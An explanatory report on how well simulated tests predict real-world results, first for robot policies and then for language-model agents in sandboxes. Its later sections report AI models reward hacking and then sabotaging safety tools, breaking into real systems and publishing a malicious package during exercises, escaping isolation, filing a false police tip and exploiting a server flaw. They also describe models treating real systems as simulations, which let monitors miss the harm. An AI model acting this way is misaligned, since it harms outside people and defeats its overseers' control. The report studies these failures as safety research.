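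Simulated scores can correlate strongly with real ones and still be inaccurate. For example, if three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in the real world and 50%, 65% and 80% of the time in simulation, the correlation is exactly 1, but the weakest policy's simulated score is 30 points too high.

Most studies also compare few policies. With five policies, a measured correlation of 0.9 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.99. The real scores are uncertain too. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

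### SIMPLER and its successors

To predict real results, a simulator usually has to resemble the particular set-up it stands in for. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real results and scores on a general collection of simulated tasks, but 0.895 when the simulations were designed to match the real experiments.

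Li and Hsu's team built SIMPLER on this principle, for policies trained on real data. They adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed recorded movements, pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to the real ones. They did not try to measure every object's friction or centre of mass.

On three kinds of task with one robot, SIMPLER's scores for six policies had an average correlation of 0.924 with their real scores and an MMRV of 0.056. The whole study used about 1,500 episodes. Averaging scores over simulators with randomized appearances gave a lower correlation of 0.778, so randomization that helps in training can make a test worse.

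Small visual details greatly affected success rates. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm texture but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected textures. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy.

The correlation was high partly because three of the six policies were the same model at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Almost any reasonable test would distinguish the first from the last.

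SIMPLER did much worse in a later comparison. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled, and calculated the agreement separately for each kind of change. The last column below counts how often each simulator's top policy was also the best on the real robot:

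| Simulator | Average Pearson correlation | Average Spearman correlation | Average MMRV | Best policy identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 |

SIMPLER has only three conditions because it did not support changes of object. The robot, the tasks and the policies all differed from those in the 2024 study, so the drop from 0.924 to 0.402 has no single clear cause. But the drop shows that a correlation measured on one set of policies may not hold for another. Noise in the real scores may also have lowered the figures, since five trials on each of nine tasks give only 45 trials per policy for each kind of change.

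### Scenes rebuilt from video

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the laborious work of building a simulator to match a real scene. A user films the scene for a few minutes, and software reconstructs it as a cloud of small coloured discs that can be viewed from any angle. The software also extracts the surfaces so that a physics engine can calculate collisions. A generative model turns photographs of objects into 3D models. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human effort and usually less than an hour in total.

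The researchers built six pairs of real and simulated scenes. They ran each policy, a version of a current vision-language-action model, 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated copy. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes and was 0.81 in the worst. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a larger set of real-robot tests, although the simulated scenes covered only part of what RoboArena tests.

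The reconstructed scenes were sufficient only after the policies had trained briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. This training was mainly meant to get them used to small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects.

Jain and colleagues used rigid objects and mostly default contact settings. They acknowledge that soft objects and complex contact are still hard to simulate, so their correlations are little evidence that simulated scores would predict real ones for folding clothes. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends the approach by fitting models of soft objects to the way the real objects behave.

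### Video models as evaluators

A video model can replace both the physics engine and the graphics. A person or another model then labels the robot's attempt in the generated video as a success or failure.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compared simulated and real scores for eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, using five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. Human judges scored the eight-second generated videos. The video model ranked the policies accurately on familiar scenes, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. For one policy, it also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most, followed by a new background and then extra objects on the table.

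Three studies from 2026 report high correlations with real success rates:

- *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877, from 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy.
- *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95, from three policies on four tasks.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002, from six policies with 90 trials each.

The last result comes from an easier test. The video model received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so the policies never had to react to mistakes in the generated images.

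The most serious known failure is imagined success, which affects scoring as well as training. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that training a video model to avoid it reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the correct rates came from a physics simulator, not a robot. Imagined success inflates the scores of weak policies most, so it also narrows the differences between policies, as *GroundedDream* reports.

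Contact causes many of the other failures. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the openly available video model Ctrl-World often produced impossible events when the robot touched objects, and it clearly misranked policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. *RoboWorld* (2026) also names objects in complicated contact as a key limitation of its model. *PiL-World* (2026) measures how far a video gets before the first obvious impossibility, such as an object vanishing or hanging in the air.

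Automated judges can also be wrong. *RoboWorld* found that its automated judge was more lenient than people, and that another language model gave high marks to videos in which almost nothing had changed. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite a test of thirteen automated judges of robot trials. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

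A single correlation can't show whether these models are reliable for every use. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that an evaluator should preserve the real ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks. A model could rank policies perfectly and still fail to show that the best one sometimes knocks a glass off the table.

### A humanoid benchmark without a hardware counterpart

Some prominent simulated scores have no published real scores to compare them with. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, had general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid by writing and running code. The ten tasks included playing a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and loading a dishwasher.

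Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Astra's lead is convincing, but the difference between Fable and Sol could easily be chance.

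Artificial Analysis does not appear to have reported the same tasks on a physical humanoid. Its earlier hardware test, from October, used robot arms. XDOF, a robotics company, also tested Astra on real robots. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the model succeeded in an average of 41.2% of trials across 16 tasks with two-armed robots, with 30 trials per task. The tasks included tying a knot and unfolding a T-shirt, and Astra managed both. The difference between 61% and 41.2% does not measure transfer loss, because the robots and tasks were different.

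The humanoid result is good evidence that a language model can work out how to control a complicated simulated body, but much weaker evidence about how often the same code would work on a real G1. For instance, the simulator can check that at least 150 millilitres of water passed through a coffee dripper, but the accuracy of that score depends on how well the simulator models pouring.

The practice episodes also let a model optimize slightly against the test. Memorizing a layout doesn't help, because the new scenes change the room, lighting, layout and details of the task. But if the model finds in practice that a badly simulated contact helps it grip a box, it can write that down and use it again in every scene. With only five practice episodes, it has few chances to find such flaws.

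### Scoring and optimizing

The policies tested in SIMPLER, PolaRiS and the Veo study learned from real demonstrations. They were not trained to raise their scores in the simulator used to test them, so they had no particular tendency to reach states that it models inaccurately. The published correlations between simulated and real scores apply to policies of this kind.

Simulated and real scores can be highly correlated even when the best simulated score is worthless as a guide to real performance. In other cases, choosing by simulated score works very well. For example, if a team has 1,000 policies whose simulated and real scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the highest simulated score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the policy with that score will have a real score about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, on average.

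If an exploiting policy that scores 5 in simulation and −2 in reality replaces one of the thousand, the correlation falls only to about 0.88. A validation study that sampled six of the policies would have a 0.6% chance of including the exploiting one. But an engineer who picks the policy with the highest simulated score will almost always choose it. Training on that score would also produce more policies like it.

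Developers want to use these simulators for more than a final check. Li and Hsu's team describes SIMPLER as a signal to guide policy improvement. If developers keep the versions that score highest, they are selecting for simulated score even if they never train policies in the simulator.

The closest thing to a direct test is an older study, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). Kadian, Truong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train nine navigation agents for 500 million steps each in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. They then scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles and ran each agent three times on each of 15 routes, both in the simulated copy and on a wheeled robot in the room itself. This made 405 simulated and 405 real runs.

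Under the settings of a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that simulated agents slid along walls they hit, while the real robot stopped. Agents had learned to cut corners by sliding, and the simulator measured each slide as a straight line, even if the line passed through the wall.

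The researchers also scored how direct each successful route was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three agents trained with sliding scored an average of 0.16 lower in the real room than in the simulated one, compared with 0.08 lower for the six trained without it. This fits the idea that training on a flaw makes the simulated score less trustworthy, but the two groups also trained with different amounts of simulated motor noise, and nine agents are too few to confirm it. Agents trained without sliding could also benefit from it by accident during the simulated test.

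Kadian and colleagues then tried turning sliding off and varying the motor noise. The best combination raised the correlation between simulated and real success from 0.18 to 0.844. This shows that researchers can repair a test once they know its flaws. But they chose the best of 22 combinations using the same nine agents, so 0.844 is probably somewhat too high. They also did not train new agents in the repaired simulator to see whether the correlation would last.

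Newer studies offer indirect evidence. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* found that training policies on ten simulated demonstrations per task improved the agreement between the REALM simulator and the real robot. With 20 per task, REALM was worse at predicting which kinds of change would hurt a policy most than it was with no simulated training. Jain and colleagues also found that too much training on simulated demonstrations lowered the correlation. The policies in both studies imitated demonstrations and did not optimize the simulated score, so the decline probably reflects overfitting to the simulator more than a search for its flaws.

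Jain and colleagues also trained policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and tested them there. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. When all the scores are this close to the maximum, they can't be used to distinguish good policies from poor ones. LIBERO was not designed to match the real scenes, so the mismatch may have causes other than training on the benchmark.

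None of these studies measured the correlation between simulated and real scores, then optimized policies on the simulated score and measured the correlation again among those policies. Birattari's swarm experiment came closer to showing the effect of optimization, because further evolution lowered the real scores. Until someone measures the correlation before and after optimization for a current evaluator, a published correlation of 0.9 justifies using the evaluator to compare policies like those in the study, but not skipping real trials of a policy chosen for its simulated score.

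## Language-model agents in simulated software environments

A language-model agent writes text that a surrounding program carries out as commands to run code, click on a web page or call a flight-booking service, for instance. Developers train and test these agents in simulated environments for much the same reasons as roboticists do. For example, an agent that practised on a real shop's website would place real orders.

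A substitute environment can have several parts. A sandbox is a computer, often a virtual one, that developers have closed off from other machines so that the agent can delete files or crash programs harmlessly. A copied website responds like the original but has no real customers or stock. A simulated user is usually another language model instructed to play a role, such as a traveller who wants to change a booking. An automated grader checks whether the agent succeeded, for instance by running tests on its code or using a language model to judge the result.

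Unlike a simulator of a mechanical system, a software sandbox can run the same program that the agent will use in practice, so a command that sorts a file does the same thing in both places. Mismatches between the sandbox and real use mostly come from what surrounds the program, including the users, the network, other companies' services and the grader.

### Robots and software agents in one framework

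Liu and colleagues sort these mismatches into the four categories they use for robots: observation, action, transition (the dynamics) and reward.

Their main example of a mismatch in observation is language. Tests of tool use mostly contain English requests. If a user asks in Chinese for the weather in Beijing, a model may choose the right tool but enter the city's name in Chinese characters, which a tool that expects English will reject. Liu and colleagues cite these error rates from an earlier study:

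| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

The models' ranking changes as well as their scores, as it did with the robot swarms. GPT-5 came fourth of five in English and first in Chinese. The scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 requests per score. With that many, chance would rarely produce either GPT-5's deficit to Granite in English or its lead in Chinese. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

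In the action category, a benchmark may offer a few clearly different tools, while a company's system has two with the same name, one with an empty description. An agent that chooses tools by name alone will do well only on the benchmark. For transitions, besides the tool that times out, Liu and colleagues describe a service that returns only part of its answer, which the agent has to notice and recover from.

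The reward can be wrong because it leaves out the time and money an agent spends. If a benchmark checks only whether the answer is right, an agent that calls a slow, expensive tool ten times scores as well as one that calls a cheap tool once. According to Liu and colleagues, changes of this kind hurt performance more in earlier tests than changes in the other three categories did.

Most of these agents are fragile, like the walking policy tuned to the wrong friction, and do not exploit the simulator's flaws. The framework also assumes that an action in the simulator changes only the simulator. This is a safe assumption for a physics engine, but several tests of language models have shown that it can be false for software environments.

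### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent that writes code can often satisfy a grader without solving the problem, as GenProg did with its empty list. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a paper Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers trained an experimental model in real coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop its Claude models, and the model learned to cheat. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

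The researchers had first given the model descriptions of ways to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided. But it suggests that an exploit can do more damage with language-model agents than in robotics. A walking policy that depends on an error in the simulator's contact physics fails on the real robot, whereas this model also behaved badly in situations unrelated to the faulty graders.

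Developers can also look for cheating with tasks that have no honest solution. Anthropic (2025) used a set called Impossible Tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An honest agent fails these tasks, so a pass reveals an exploit without a second environment. The method misses agents that try to cheat and fail, and an agent with no honest option may cheat more often than one that has a choice. Cheating rates can also be measured wrongly, and Anthropic later corrected its published figures for these tasks.

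Agents can also exploit faults in the sandbox itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes. The search found no model that had broken through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a breach of outside systems.

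Dharna and colleagues conclude from their case studies that training on internet-scale data has not solved the older problem of agents gaming their objectives, and that the new models' abilities can "supercharge" this gaming.

### Exercises that reached the internet

The most serious cases come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a secret piece of data. In 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during such exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

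The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and fifteen systems installed it.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access (Fortune, 2026, reports the same count). They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found the fourth incident in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

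In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 11% and 35%. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. The rate in Anthropic's larger count is very different, but that count covers several models and many runs that may have offered no easy way out of the test environment, and it includes only break-ins. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use, because in both cases the models had been told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

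Agents can also escape from isolated test environments. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave one and had then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes incidents that came from more ordinary work. Anthropic sorted them into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or fee, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

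In one evaluation that used the real web as its test environment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

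This happened on July 18, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but the form still reached the police. The same action would have been harmless on a copy of the website, and perhaps a correct solution to the task.

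Anthropic describes most of the other behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The company, which was assessing its own models, judges that the real-world impact was minimal and that the cases were much less severe than the break-ins. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

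### Finding flaws by reading code

Evolution found the flaws in Sims's simulator by trial and error, but a language model can read a program, recognise a kind of mistake from its training data, and work out how to exploit it.

In one of the October cases, Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool on a university's server but could not reach it. According to Bot Mutiny, the model obtained some of the server's code, found a security flaw in it and used the flaw to run commands on the server. No optimizer had rewarded the model for earlier attempts on that server.

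This weakens one of the reasons optimizers miss flaws, which is that some flaws are almost impossible to reach by chance. Random search would need about a trillion episodes to find the exploit in the earlier example, which takes twenty correct choices in a row, but an agent that understands the code could work out all twenty before its first attempt.

Trial and error still plays a part. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach these models to code, and that training may have rewarded persistence or similar tricks. A run of 10 hours or more also leaves time for many failed attempts. The models' written reasoning is not enough to determine how much was insight and how much was trial and error because, as Anthropic acknowledges, models do not always write down everything that influences them.

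### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in the test than in use, as Ofria's organisms did. Unlike them, a language model can reason about whether a website looks real or a name sounds invented.

In the four incidents, the models often wrongly concluded that they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote this repeatedly while it was acting on the real internet. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its connection was real and decided that it was looking at a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted this model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs, so its stopping may have been luck.

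At first Anthropic took the models' statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them carry on with the task. Several experiments on Mythos 5 support this:

- Separate copies of the model saw single outputs from the incident without the preceding context. They were much more likely to recognise them as coming from a real system.
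- Researchers edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- In follow-up questions, the model admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers.

Measurements of the model's internal activity also suggested, though only weakly, that it was less sure than it claimed.

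These findings make it hard to interpret later tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in the harmful behaviours about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

Let $q$ be the probability that a model concludes it is in a simulation, and let $h_{\text{sim}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ be the probabilities of a harmful action after it concludes that its surroundings are simulated or real. The overall rate of harmful actions is

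$$h = q\,h_{\text{sim}} + (1-q)\,h_{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose a model recognises the simulation in 90% of test runs, acts harmfully in a third of those, and never does so when it thinks the system is real. The test would show harmful actions in 30% of runs. The rate would be about 3% on a real system that the model mistakes for a simulation 10% of the time, but it could be 30% on a real system as confusing as the misconfigured exercises. A simulated test can't measure how often the model makes this mistake on real systems.

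The formula also assumes that the conclusion affects the action. For Mythos 5, the edited transcripts suggest that the conclusion was at least partly an excuse. If so, $h_{\text{real}}$ would not be near zero, and persuading the model that its surroundings were real would help less than the formula implies.

### Repairs to environments, graders and models

The simplest fix is to cut off live internet access. Anthropic did this for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable, and AISI no longer enables access by default. Anthropic thinks isolation would have prevented the four incidents, but OpenAI's case shows that a capable model may find a way out of an isolated environment. Isolation also makes a test less realistic when the agent's real job is to use the web.

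Clearer instructions help some models. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. According to a Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks that clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits would probably have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so a model that behaves well only under precise instructions will still misbehave in ordinary use.

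Anthropic also built monitors that block an action before it runs. They reliably caught the behaviour from the break-ins, and separate tooling blocked every case in the October report. The second result may overstate how well the tooling works, because Anthropic tested it on the cases that had prompted the company to act. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had described its surroundings as simulated so convincingly that these monitors did not treat the harm as real.

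Developers can hide some of a grader's checks from the agent. If an agent passes 95% of the tests it can read and 60% of those it can't, it has probably fitted its code to the visible ones. Hidden tests work like a second simulator and have the same weakness, since they can't reveal a fault that neither set checks for. Anthropic has renewed efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour, but says that this kind of cheating gets harder to reduce as models improve.

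Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomization, in which wording, tool names and failures vary. This should make agents more robust, but it offers less protection against exploits because a language model, like the robot policies with memory, can check which version of the environment it is in and use a flaw wherever one exists.

Training can also limit the damage from exploits that developers fail to remove. In the November 2025 paper, preventing the cheating and making safety training more varied both reduced the wider misbehaviour. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that environment. A model told this still learned to exploit the graders, but it no longer generalised from cheating to sabotage.

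Anthropic later found that adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test the models had not trained on. That test does not show how the models will behave on real systems, and Anthropic says that building tests that do is an open research problem. Its pre-release checks had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is investigating the four incidents.
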